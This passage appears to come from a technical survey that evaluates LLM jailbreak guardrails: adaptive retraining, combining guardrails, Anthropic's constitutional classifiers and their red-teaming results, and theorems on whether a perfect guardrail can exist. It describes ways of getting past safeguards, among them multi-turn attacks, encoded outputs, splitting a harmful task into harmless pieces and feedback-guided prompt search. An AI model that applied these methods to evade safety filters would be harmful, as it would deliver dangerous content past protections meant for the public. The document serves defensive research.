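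After seeing one example of each type of jailbreak, this method cut the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three protected models, by 99.6% on new prompts of the same types. It cut the ASR by 93.6% on variants that Peng and colleagues had altered to imitate attackers who modify an old method. The generated variations lowered the average ASR from about 12%, when the guardrail trained only on the observed jailbreaks, to 1.3% with the full set.

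Refusals of harmless queries increased only slightly, but Peng and colleagues acknowledge that taking the training and test queries from the same collection probably helped. They also chose the altered attacks in advance, so nobody searched for weaknesses in the updated guardrail. They warn that attackers who know about the method may find some.

Later systems are designed to automate the whole cycle. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a guardrail that retrains when it receives a prompt unlike its training data. The guardrail reached its best performance on new waves of jailbreaks after a median of two update steps. When Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, the two kinds of misinformation never triggered retraining, because those prompts looked like ordinary text.

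Ming and colleagues describe Sangfor's system, in which people first confirm each new threat and provide at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 harmful and harmless training samples, and the system retrains the guardrail on these and samples kept from earlier threats. The new version goes into service only if it scores at least 95 on the new threat and loses no more than five points on any old one. An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when staff did it by hand.

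For gambling requests, the update raised the share caught from 43% to 99% and cut the false positive rate from 18% to 1.5%. The final version scored between 92 and 97 on published versions of the three jailbreak methods, which it had not trained on. Over two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the language models couldn't write good training samples. These results come from the system's vendor. The system handles only single-turn exchanges, so it doesn't address the adaptive conversations that beat every guardrail in Wang and colleagues' tests.

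The 16 to 24 hours also leave out the time before anyone notices the threat. Suppose people try a new jailbreak 50 times a day and succeed 60% of the time, which gives 30 harmful answers a day. If the operator takes two weeks to notice and one day to update the guardrail, the total is 450. An instant update would prevent only 30 of them, while noticing a week earlier would prevent 210.

Whether 450 harmful answers are tolerable depends on what they contain. Peng and colleagues think updates are suitable when each failure does little damage, but may be inadequate when a single answer can do serious harm. They add that attackers may first try a jailbreak on minor requests, which would give the operator a chance to spot it before anyone uses it for something worse.

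## Can several guardrails together do what one cannot?

If guardrails miss different attacks, an operator can run several at once and block whatever any of them catches. The gain depends on how much their misses overlap, which can't be worked out from their separate pass guardrail rates (PGRs). ActorAttack is a good example of this difficulty, because Wang and colleagues sent the same 600 multi-turn queries to every guardrail.

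With Llama-3 as the protected model, WildGuard let 75.7% of these queries through when it read prompts, and GuardReasoner let through 74.0%. Gradient Cuff, which examines the model's gradients, let through 64.8%. If the three made their mistakes independently, the share that got past all of them would be

$$0.757 \times 0.740 \times 0.648 \approx 0.363.$$

Nothing guarantees independence, though. The best case for the defender is that the three catch entirely different queries. Together they then catch 24.3% + 26.0% + 35.2% = 85.5%, and 14.5% get through. In the worst case, Gradient Cuff already catches everything that the other two catch, so they add nothing and 64.8% get through. In general, if $k$ guardrails have pass rates $p_1, \dots, p_k$ on the same prompts, the share $p_{\text{all}}$ that passes all of them obeys

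$$\max\bigl(0,\; p_1 + \dots + p_k - (k-1)\bigr) \;\le\; p_{\text{all}} \;\le\; \min(p_1, \dots, p_k).$$

Any value from 14.5% to 64.8% fits the published figures.

The attack success rate (ASR) is just as uncertain. ActorAttack succeeded 22.7% of the time against the unguarded Llama-3, 15.0% with WildGuard, 14.3% with GuardReasoner and 11.8% with Gradient Cuff. If Llama-3 answers a given query the same way each time, the ASR with all three guardrails together could be anywhere from zero to the 11.8% of Gradient Cuff alone.

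Counting the queries that all three guardrails let through would show whether they block more together than any one does alone. Wang and colleagues promise insights into "optimizing defense combinations" in the abstract of the 2025 version of their SoK, but they tested each guardrail separately. Xu and colleagues also added their five defences one at a time, so neither benchmark shows how well a combination would work.

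Xu and colleagues' results suggest that Hidden State Guard and Llama Guard could be a useful pair. Hidden State Guard missed much of the translation attack MultiJail, but Llama Guard cut that attack's ASR to about 6% on Mistral and 13% on Llama-3. Both guardrails only read prompts, and MultiJail doesn't adapt to defences, so the pair should do at least as well against it as Llama Guard alone, apart from chance variation in the models' answers. ActorBreaker is harder to stop, since neither guardrail got its ASR below 30% on either model.

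These upper limits hold only for guardrails that allow or block a prompt without changing it. With SmoothLLM, which alters prompts, ActorAttack's success rate on Llama-3 rose to 89.3%, so adding such a guardrail to a combination could make it worse.

The calculation also fails for X-Teaming, because it wrote new prompts for each guardrail. Against three guardrails at once, it would search for prompts that get past all three.

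### The price in harmless requests

When an operator blocks everything that any guardrail flags, false positives also accumulate. A single mistaken flag is enough to block a harmless request, so the combined false positive rate (FPR) is at least the highest individual rate and can be as high as the sum of the individual rates.

If the best guardrail in Wang and colleagues' comparison had a false positive rate close to zero on harmless prompts that look toxic, their normalised scores imply rates of roughly 12% for WildGuard and 10% each for GuardReasoner and Gradient Cuff. Together, the three would block between about 12% and 32% of such prompts, depending on how much their false positives overlap.

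An operator can also block only what all the guardrails flag, which reverses the limits.

| Rule | Attacks let through | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Block if any guardrail flags | at most the lowest PGR | at least the highest FPR |
| Block only if all guardrails flag | at least the highest PGR | at most the lowest FPR |

A compromise is to average the guardrails' scores, so that mild suspicion from two of them can be enough for a block.

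A fair test of a combination should adjust its thresholds until it blocks as many harmless requests as a single guardrail does. Otherwise, the combination may catch more attacks only because it is stricter. Once the FPR is fixed, the gain depends on how strongly the guardrails' misses are correlated. If two guardrails have miss rates $m_1$ and $m_2$, and the correlation between their misses is $\rho$, the share of attacks that both miss is

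$$m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}.$$

Suppose two guardrails each miss 10% of attacks. If their misses are uncorrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 5.5% do, and with a correlation of 1, both miss the same attacks, so the second guardrail adds no protection. Some correlation is likely in practice, because developers often train guard models on similar data and some attacks are hard for every guard model to detect.

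### Written rules for a narrow domain

The strongest evidence for layered guardrails comes from Anthropic. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to stop only jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which would give a non-expert reliable, detailed answers to most of the questions that come up in a weapons project.

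Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that describes permitted and forbidden content. It permits explanations of school chemistry, for example, but forbids content on purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without the usual training to refuse then wrote requests and answers for each category. The researchers produced more examples by translating and paraphrasing these, and by rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a language model invent new attacks. If a new threat appears, the developers can change the rules and generate new training data without collecting real examples of misuse.

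Two classifiers learn from this material and from a large stock of harmless text. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it, and after each token it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If $z_t$ is its raw score at token $t$ and $\sigma$ is the function that turns scores into probabilities, the system in effect monitors the running maximum

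$$p_t = \max_{\tau \le t} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

and stops the answer when $p_t$ exceeds a threshold. Users can therefore still watch the answer appear word by word.

Sharma and colleagues designed each of the two classifiers to catch attacks the other would miss. For example, they trained the input classifier to block prompts meant to make the model's answer unreadable to the output classifier. An operator who stacks three guardrails from different developers does not get this coordination.

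### Thousands of hours of attacks

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, an exercise known as red teaming. They estimate that 183 actively took part and spent about 4,720 hours in total (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). Each participant had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000. Participants knew how the system was built and could revise a submission after learning which answers had counted.

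An answer counted if it contained at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions by that standard, although nine answered more than six. When answers needed the full level of detail, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all their reports.

Several attacks got partly detailed answers to at least seven of the ten questions, so the prototype was not a universal guardrail by any strict standard. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers scored higher than their usefulness warranted, because participants had learned to exploit the grading.

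One reported jailbreak first looked like a complete success, but it relied on a software error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the output. Sharma and colleagues did not count it as a successful jailbreak because the classifier had worked. A real attacker would still have got the text, so testers need to attack the whole deployed system as well as the classifier.

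The prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service. That rate is too high for a commercial product, so the result mainly shows how well a very strict system can resist jailbreaks.

Simon Willison, a software developer, objected on his blog in February 2025 that the target was a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

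Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because a complex process has many steps, and a novice needs help with most of them. In their simplified calculation, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%. This calculation is a good reason to worry most about universal jailbreaks, but it assumes that the attacker needs the language model at every step. Someone who already knows nine of the ten steps needs only one answer, and a partial jailbreak may supply it.

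### What each layer added

Sharma and colleagues then took a 10% sample of the participants' prompts and replayed them against the system with different layers switched on.

| Protection | ASR |
|---|---|
| No safety training, no classifiers | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The input classifier stopped about 86% of the attacks that got past the model's safety training, and the output classifier stopped 75% of the attacks that remained. Working out how much the two classifiers overlap would also require the attack success rate with the output classifier alone.

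The starting rate was low because participants often changed the meaning of a question to get it past the classifiers. The prompts were also static by this stage.

### A version people could use

Sharma and colleagues built a more practical version that covered only chemical weapons. They listed more kinds of permitted content, reset the thresholds and built the classifiers from a smaller model. They then ran an automated test with 5,681 jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the augmented training data. The attack success rate fell from 86% without classifiers to 4.4% with them.

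In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, an increase that could be due to chance. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The system also needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone.

These figures are impressive, but they can't be combined with the red-teaming results. People spent thousands of hours attacking the version that refused 44% of traffic, while the version with few refusals faced only automated attacks.

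Anthropic then opened a system of this kind to the public for a week and described the results in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a blog post that shares the paper's main title. In that week, 339 people spent a total of about 3,700 hours trying to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be borderline.

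Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in normal service it could update them after finding a weakness and investigate users who repeatedly set them off.

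### Reading both sides of the conversation

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the successor in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Their further tests of the older system had found attacks that exploited its use of two separate classifiers, one of which received the prompt and the other only the answer. Some answers look harmless unless one also knows what the user asked.

These attacks tended to make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two of them to Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. A successful jailbreak may therefore produce poor answers, but the gap between the two scores suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

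The remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt. It took 50% more compute to run than the older pair of classifiers, so Cunningham and colleagues looked for ways to use it less often.

They put a smaller classifier in front of it, which reads every exchange and passes about 10% on to the larger one, which decides whether to block. Since the smaller classifier uses about a third as much compute, the pair uses roughly $1/3 + 0.1 = 0.43$ times as much as running the larger classifier on everything.

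This arrangement blocks an exchange only if both classifiers flag it. It keeps refusals low, but an attack that fools either classifier gets through. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the classifier that needs less computation to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal red-teaming data. The arrangement saves computation but cannot catch anything the other classifier would have missed.

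### Combining different kinds of evidence

The final system uses a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the protected model's internal activations at each token. The model has already computed these activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example with open models from Google, Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

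They compared the probe with two separate classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming by people whose attempts were not in the training data. They set the thresholds so that each classifier and each combination refused 0.1% of a public collection of chats. Any gain therefore came from better detection rather than greater strictness.

Combining the probe with the larger of the two separate classifiers gave the lowest attack success rate, well below that of either alone. Combining the two separate classifiers helped much less. Their scores were also more strongly correlated with each other than with the probe's, which would be expected if classifiers that process the same text tend to make similar mistakes. The probe uses the model's internal state instead.

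Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each combination on the same data they used to test it, which makes the results look slightly better than they are. But equal weights did almost as well for the best pair, so tuning is unlikely to explain most of the gain. However, the attacks in this test were static.

In the finished version, the probe checks everything and passes about 5.5% of traffic to the separate classifier. The system then blocks on the basis of a combined score,

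$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

The system can still block an exchange that the probe and the classifier each rate as only mildly suspicious. However, the 94.5% of exchanges that pass the probe's first check never reach the classifier, so any attack among them gets past the whole system.

### Few successes, few data

Cunningham and colleagues used external red teamers to compare four systems. They call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it gets a system to answer more than five of eight target questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

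| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap and expensive classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in compute is very large, but the gain in security is less certain because all these counts are small. If the final system were as easy to beat as the oldest, we would expect 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries. Assuming discoveries are independent random events, the chance of finding one or none would still be about 12%. If the final system were only as hard to beat as the one that combines low-compute and high-compute classifiers, the expected number would be 1.7 and the chance about 48%, so the data give no real reason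 to think it is harder to beat than that system.

The tests also differed in which Claude models the systems protected, and Cunningham and colleagues changed the questions and payments partway through.

The improvement in refusals should also be read with caution. Cunningham and colleagues contrast a refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, but their own version of the older system refused only 0.073%. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less than the final one. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, which matters to chemists and biologists even if it barely affects the average over all traffic.

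Still, 0.05% is one request in 2,000, far below the false positive rates in Wang and colleagues' benchmark. A company can run this system on a popular product without annoying many of its customers.

The counts of universal jailbreaks support the same conclusion. Red teamers found four against the oldest system, after an average of 27 hours each, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. They found none against the final system in 1,736 hours.

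The paid volunteers in the bounty programme had also found no universal jailbreak against the system that combines low-compute and high-compute classifiers. Experts outside the programme did find one, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Paid volunteers can therefore miss a universal jailbreak that exists, and they may have missed one in the final system.

The final system does not meet the definition of a universal guardrail at any strict level. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find and yielded answers to at least six of the eight questions, a success rate of at least 75%. The layers made such attacks rare and time-consuming to find but did not eliminate them.

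### Government testers still get through

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has an advantage over any single developer because it can compare systems from several companies. In December 2025 it published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which is based on two years of testing, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* (2025). In the overview, the institute says it found universal jailbreaks in every system it examined.

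They also found that some systems had become much harder to break. An expert needed about 40 times as long to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in one leading system as in another released six months earlier. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk that December, Davies (2025) said the time needed had risen from ten minutes to seven hours for some models.

The 40-fold figure compares two systems in one domain, so it does not measure the whole industry's rate of progress. The AI Security Institute stresses that safeguards differ greatly between models and that it has become harder to get answers to only some kinds of request.

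Davies, who works at the institute, reported that it took about five hours to get past the safeguards against biological misuse and about ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found that a model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in its resistance to jailbreaks ($R^2 = 0.097$). He concludes that the improvement comes from work on safeguards, not from more capable models. If he is right, safeguards in areas that receive less of this work will stay easy to get past even as models improve.

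Even a seven-hour delay can help against a determined expert, because a longer search gives the operator more chances to notice. Participants in the test of Anthropic's final system sent about 114 queries an hour. An operator that watches for accounts with many blocked requests could suspend a real attacker well before the search succeeds. This works less well if the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts, and it doesn't help once someone publishes a jailbreak that others can use on the first attempt.

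### What a narrow domain leaves out

Limiting a guardrail to one subject makes it easier to define what is forbidden and to generate training examples across the whole subject. It also keeps refusals down, because very few ordinary conversations involve chemical or biological weapons. The guardrail can therefore be strict on that subject without most users noticing. People with legitimate work in the field do notice, but a refusal rate averaged over all traffic doesn't show how often they are refused.

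A guardrail for weapons does not protect against fraud, harassment or malicious software. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that tests on preset questions in a chatbot do not show how well the guardrail would work in other settings. It also protects only a model that its developer runs, because anyone who downloads an open model can leave the guardrail off. Davies reports that open models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

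A company could build a separate guardrail for each dangerous subject. If each of 20 guardrails refused 0.05% of traffic, together they would refuse at most 1%. That would be acceptable, but a rate as low as 0.05% requires a subject that most people never discuss. Computer security is much harder, because a programmer who wants to fix a flaw and an attacker who wants to exploit it may ask the same question. A guardrail there would either block many legitimate users or let many attackers through.

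## Is there a mathematical reason why no guardrail can be universal?

Every guardrail in the experiments let some attacks through, but experiments cannot show that all future guardrails will too. Since 2023, several groups have tried to answer the question mathematically. Their theorems rule out a perfect guardrail in some idealised settings, and rule out even a useful prompt filter for one specially constructed model. None of them establishes a minimum share of attacks that a guardrail for an existing chatbot must miss.

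### Problems that no program can always solve

A problem is decidable if some program finishes with the right answer in every case. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a program $D$ could. One could then write a program that runs $D$ on its own code and does the opposite of what $D$ predicts, so $D$ would be wrong about that program.

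Rice's theorem (1953) extends this to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or none has. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) applied it to language models in *LLM Censorship*. These models write programs, so a guardrail might have to block exactly those that do something harmful, which no algorithm can do for all programs. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives a simpler reason why a list of known bad programs fails. Infinitely many programs share the same harmful behaviour, so a finite list always leaves some out.

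*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted. Running the program could reveal a violation but could never show that it is safe.

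Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, worked out exactly when a perfect guardrail is possible. Let $B$ be the set of forbidden outputs, and call a guardrail exact if it blocks everything in $B$ and nothing else. If the model can produce every finite string, then

$$\text{an exact guardrail exists} \iff B \text{ is decidable}.$$

An exact guardrail exists exactly when $B$ is decidable, because a program that decides $B$ can serve as the guardrail, and an exact guardrail can be used to decide $B$. A ban on listed phrases is decidable, but a ban on programs that perform a harmful action is not. If a policy is undecidable, every guardrail for it makes infinitely many errors.

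Real chatbots' outputs have a maximum length, so only finitely many are possible. In principle a table could list the right verdict for each, so an exact guardrail exists even if nobody knows how to build it. A rule about only the first $T$ steps of a program is also decidable, because the guardrail can run those steps. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must run for nearly $T$ steps on some programs. In his simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the hard cases were atypical and came from programs written to defeat the checker.

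Undecidability also doesn't rule out a universal guardrail in the sense defined earlier, with a highest attack success rate $e$ and a false positive rate $d$. It rules out only an exact guardrail, where $e = d = 0$. Amer and colleagues point out that some finite list of outputs covers, say, 98% of ordinary use. A guardrail that passes only the permitted outputs on that list stops every forbidden output and blocks less than 2% of ordinary ones. So a guardrail with $e = 0$ and $d = 2\%$ exists for every policy, decidable or not. However, the list would be extremely long, and the proof doesn't show how to compile it.

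### When the guardrail has less to go on than the model

Glukhov and colleagues prove a second theorem, for outputs of limited length. They assume that the model can put its answer into any code the user describes. The coded version of a forbidden text should also be forbidden, because the user can decode it. But for any innocent text, some code turns a forbidden text into exactly that one, and a guardrail that checks only the output can't rule out that the user knows the code. If the guardrail must block every text that could be a coded forbidden one, it must permit either everything or nothing.

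The theorem's weak point is the word "could", which makes even a weather report suspect, because somebody might have a code in which it means something else. The theorem does not apply to a guardrail that judges by what is likely. Glukhov and colleagues also say that their strict result does not apply to a check with access to both the prompt and the answer, and that they did not consider a model's internal states. Their result therefore does not cover Anthropic's exchange classifier or its probe.

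A guardrail may have all the text it needs but too little computing time to process it. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) bases its main theorem on time-lock puzzles. Such a puzzle is quick to make and hides a message that anyone can recover, but only by running a set number of computing steps in sequence, so extra computers don't help. Cryptographers have good candidates, but their security depends on the unproved assumption that no shortcut exists, so the theorem is conditional.

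Let $G$ be a source of varied, harmless prompts. The theorem states that there is an attacker's source $G'$, about as fast as $G$, and a model $M'$ that gives harmful answers to prompts from $G'$. For every filter $F$ that runs much faster than $M'$,

$$\Pr_{z \sim G'}[F \text{ blocks } z] \approx \Pr_{z \sim G}[F \text{ blocks } z].$$

The attack hides the harmful request for longer than the filter can run, but $M'$ has time to recover it. A filter that blocks 2% of harmless prompts will then block only about 2% of attacks, giving a pass guardrail rate of about 98%. Unlike undecidability, this would mean a serious failure at any reasonable threshold.

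However, the theorem proves only that some model $M'$ has this weakness. Ball and colleagues constructed $M'$ for the proof and acknowledge that it may behave in a contrived way. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) extends the result to "any filter-based alignment system", which is more than the theorem proves.

Ball and colleagues answer that contrived weaknesses have foreshadowed real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. Quanta Magazine reports that another team, inspired by this work, got past the filters of several commercial chatbots. The gap in computing power is therefore a real concern, but researchers have to measure how much it matters for a given chatbot.

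This theorem doesn't cover filters as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues argue that anyone who had such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model. That argument is less convincing when an operator mostly trusts its model and needs the powerful filter for only a small share of traffic, as in Anthropic's later systems. Two further theorems cover stronger filters but assume that the model cooperates with the attacker.

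Ball and colleagues' theorem on outputs covers even filters that run longer than the model. For the proof, they constructed both the model and the standard of harm so that harm is hard to recognise. A business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain customers would be an example of hidden harm. They note that if harmful answers are easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build. Detailed instructions for a weapon are closer to that case, so the theorem gives little reason to expect that output guardrails must miss them.

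### A bad prompt may exist without anyone being able to find it

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied safety training instead of separate guardrails. They treat the model's text as a mixture,

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+,$$

where $P_-$ produces badly behaved text and $\alpha$ is its weight before any prompt. A score from −1 to 1 measures behaviour, and $P_-$ scores at most $\gamma$, a negative number, on average after any prompt. The two parts must also differ enough. Given a text from $P_-$, each further sentence must favour $P_-$ over $P_+$ by more than $\beta$ on average, measured as a logarithm. Then for any $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a prompt of about

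$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences that brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \varepsilon$. The proof works like updating a belief on evidence. Each sentence that is more typical of $P_-$ raises the weight of $P_-$, until it dominates. Training that makes bad behaviour rare but leaves $\alpha$ above zero can therefore only lengthen the prompt.

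For Meta's Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate $\ln(1/\alpha)$ at 18 to 30 and $\beta$ at 5 to 20. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives a prompt length of one to seven sentences, even though $\ln(1/\alpha) = 18$ means the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 66 million. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting prompt length could in theory serve as a guardrail, but a limit this short would make the chatbot nearly useless. The estimates come from traits such as agreeableness and opposition to immigration, and they use retrained models to approximate $P_-$, so they may not apply to instructions for weapons.

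The theorem does not include a separate guardrail. In the closest version, the operator draws $n$ answers and picks the best behaved, which adds only $(\ln n)/\beta$ sentences to the prompt. With 100 answers and $\beta = 5$, that is less than one sentence. But this procedure must return one of the answers, whereas an output guardrail can block all 100.

The most widely publicised claim comes from NIST. In June 2026 NIST announced a proof that there is "no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust" against adversarial prompts. The proof is by Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, and adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which says that a fixed set of mathematical rules leaves some truths unproved. Vassilev's theorem states that for any checker $C$ there is a truth $T$ about forbidden prompts such that

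$$C(T, p) \ne 1 \quad \text{for every proof } p.$$

In the proof, $T$ is the statement that every program that outputs a certain prompt $x$ is longer than $n$. Suppose the checker could confirm such a statement for a large $n$. A program could then try all possible proofs until one passed, and print the corresponding $x$. The program's length grows only as fast as $\log n$, so for large $n$ it is shorter than $n$, which contradicts the statement the checker confirmed.

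The unprovable truth therefore concerns how far a prompt can be compressed, not whether it is harmful. If a policy forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb", a guardrail can enforce it without mistakes by searching for the word. Yet the policy forbids infinitely many prompts, and the theorem holds for it as for any other. Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this doesn't follow from his theorem. It may still be true of policies that depend on meaning.

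NIST's practical advice does not depend on the proof. It recommends constantly searching for new attacks, making frequent updates and planning how to limit the damage. The aim is to make a new exploit require more resources than attackers have, which matters more than whether a bad prompt exists.

Suppose exactly one string of 20 characters, made up of 26 letters and the space, gets past a guardrail. There are $27^{20}$, or about $4 \times 10^{28}$, possible strings. If the attacker learns only whether each string passed, trying them all at a million a second would take about $10^{15}$ years. Now suppose the same string gets through, but the system also reveals how many characters, counted from the start, are correct. The attacker can then find one character at a time and needs at most $27 \times 20 = 540$ tries. A limit of 100 tries per account is unnecessary in the first case, and in the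 second the attacker could get around it with six accounts.

### Which guardrails the theorems cover

Some defences rewrite a prompt instead of blocking it. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit for these. Let $f(x)$ be a harm score for the model's answer to prompt $x$, with answers below a threshold $\tau$ counted as safe, and let $D(x)$ be the rewritten prompt. The theorem assumes that the space of prompts has no gaps and contains both safe and unsafe prompts. A rewriter then can't do all of the following:

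- give similar prompts similar rewrites (continuity),
- leave every safe prompt unchanged,
- make $f(D(x)) < \tau$ for every prompt.

This is because a series of safe prompts can approach a point on the threshold, where the score is exactly $\tau$. The rewriter leaves each of these prompts unchanged, so by continuity it also leaves that point unchanged. The failure may be no worse than this borderline case, but under further assumptions a whole region of prompts remains unsafe after rewriting.

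A guardrail that switches abruptly from "allow" to "block" is not continuous, so the impossibility result does not apply to it. Bhatt and colleagues exclude hard classifiers, output filters, combinations of defences, safety training and human review from the result.

| Theorem | Guardrail as capable as the model | Checks on outputs | Checks on internal states | Would a limit on tries help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
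| Undecidable policies (Amer and colleagues) | covered | covered, if outputs have no maximum length | the same argument applies | not addressed |
| Coded outputs (Glukhov and colleagues) | covered | covered, if the check has only the output | not covered | not addressed |
| Prompt filters (Ball and colleagues) | not covered | not covered | not covered | no, for the constructed model |
| Output filters (Ball and colleagues) | covered | covered, if harm is hard to recognise | not covered | not addressed |
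| Safety training (Wolf and colleagues) | not covered | only picking the best of $n$ answers | not covered | not addressed |
| Prompt rewriting (Bhatt and colleagues) | covered | not covered | not covered | not addressed |

Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals. This supports using guardrails that check internal states, such as Anthropic's probe, but doesn't guarantee that a probe will work.

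### Harmful tasks made of harmless parts

Glukhov and colleagues also describe a problem that would remain even if a guardrail judged every text correctly. A harmful result $w$ may consist of pieces $e_1, \dots, e_k$ that somebody puts together according to a plan $S$:

$$w = S(e_1, \dots, e_k).$$

Each piece can be harmless and useful to many people. A reporter might similarly uncover a secret merger by asking several employees one harmless question each.

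A guardrail that checks single messages must treat identical messages the same way, even if only one of the senders has a harmful plan. Checking a whole conversation or account works better only if it contains all the requests that serve the plan.

Even a company that links all its accounts may see only part of the evidence of misuse, because an attacker can also use models the company doesn't run. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024) found that a weak model completed harmful tasks more often with help from a strong, safe model than either model did alone.

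The definition of a universal guardrail also has a gap. If no single output is harmful, the attack success rate is zero, so a guardrail can meet the definition even though the attacker still gets the harmful result.

In practice, an attacker who divides a task has to know the plan and which pieces to ask for. A chatbot that can print single letters can supply the pieces of any text, but that helps only someone who already knows the text. Novices are the least likely to know the plan, though Glukhov and colleagues warn that the model might supply that too. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) found that dividing tasks gave attackers a modest advantage, which was smaller for computer security questions than for biology questions.

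A defender can also try to limit the total amount of forbidden information a model reveals, instead of judging each answer separately. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (2024) describes a defence that guarantees such a limit by adding randomness to the responses. A stricter limit makes the model less useful to everyone.

### What defenders can guarantee

Some proofs show that a defence can work. Suppose an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use other software, must never delete a file. No check can predict for every possible program whether it will delete a file. But Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can block every deletion and nothing else if it observes every action and can stop each one before it happens. This doesn't help when the text itself is harmful, because the monitor would have to judge the text before delivering it.

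A developer can also restrict the programs. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) stresses that Rice's theorem applies when the programming language can express any computation. A more limited language may therefore make the rule decidable.

For jailbreaks, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, developed a certified defence, meaning one with a proof that it withstands every attack of a stated kind. Their method, erase-and-check, uses an ordinary safety filter $h$, where $h(P) = 1$ means that the filter flags prompt $P$. In the simplest case the attacker adds a string $\alpha$ of at most $m$ tokens to the end of a harmful prompt. Erase-and-check removes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to $m$, and runs the filter on the full prompt and on every shortened version. If the filter flags any of them, the method blocks the prompt. One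 of these versions is the original $P$, so

$$h(P) = 1 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{EC}_m(P + \alpha) = 1 \quad \text{for every } \alpha \text{ with } |\alpha| \le m.$$

The guarantee covers strings that nobody has tried yet, and an attacker who knows exactly how the method works can't get round it with an addition of this length.

With Llama 2 as the filter and $m = 20$, Kumar and colleagues certified 92% of their harmful test prompts and let through 97% of the harmless ones. The filter fails to flag the other 8% of harmful prompts even without an attack. A small classifier trained for the task reached 100% and 98%. On these test prompts, the Llama 2 version is a universal guardrail over all added endings of up to 20 tokens, at $e = 8\%$ and $d = 3\%$. No benchmark could have established this by testing every ending, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about $10^{90}$ of them.

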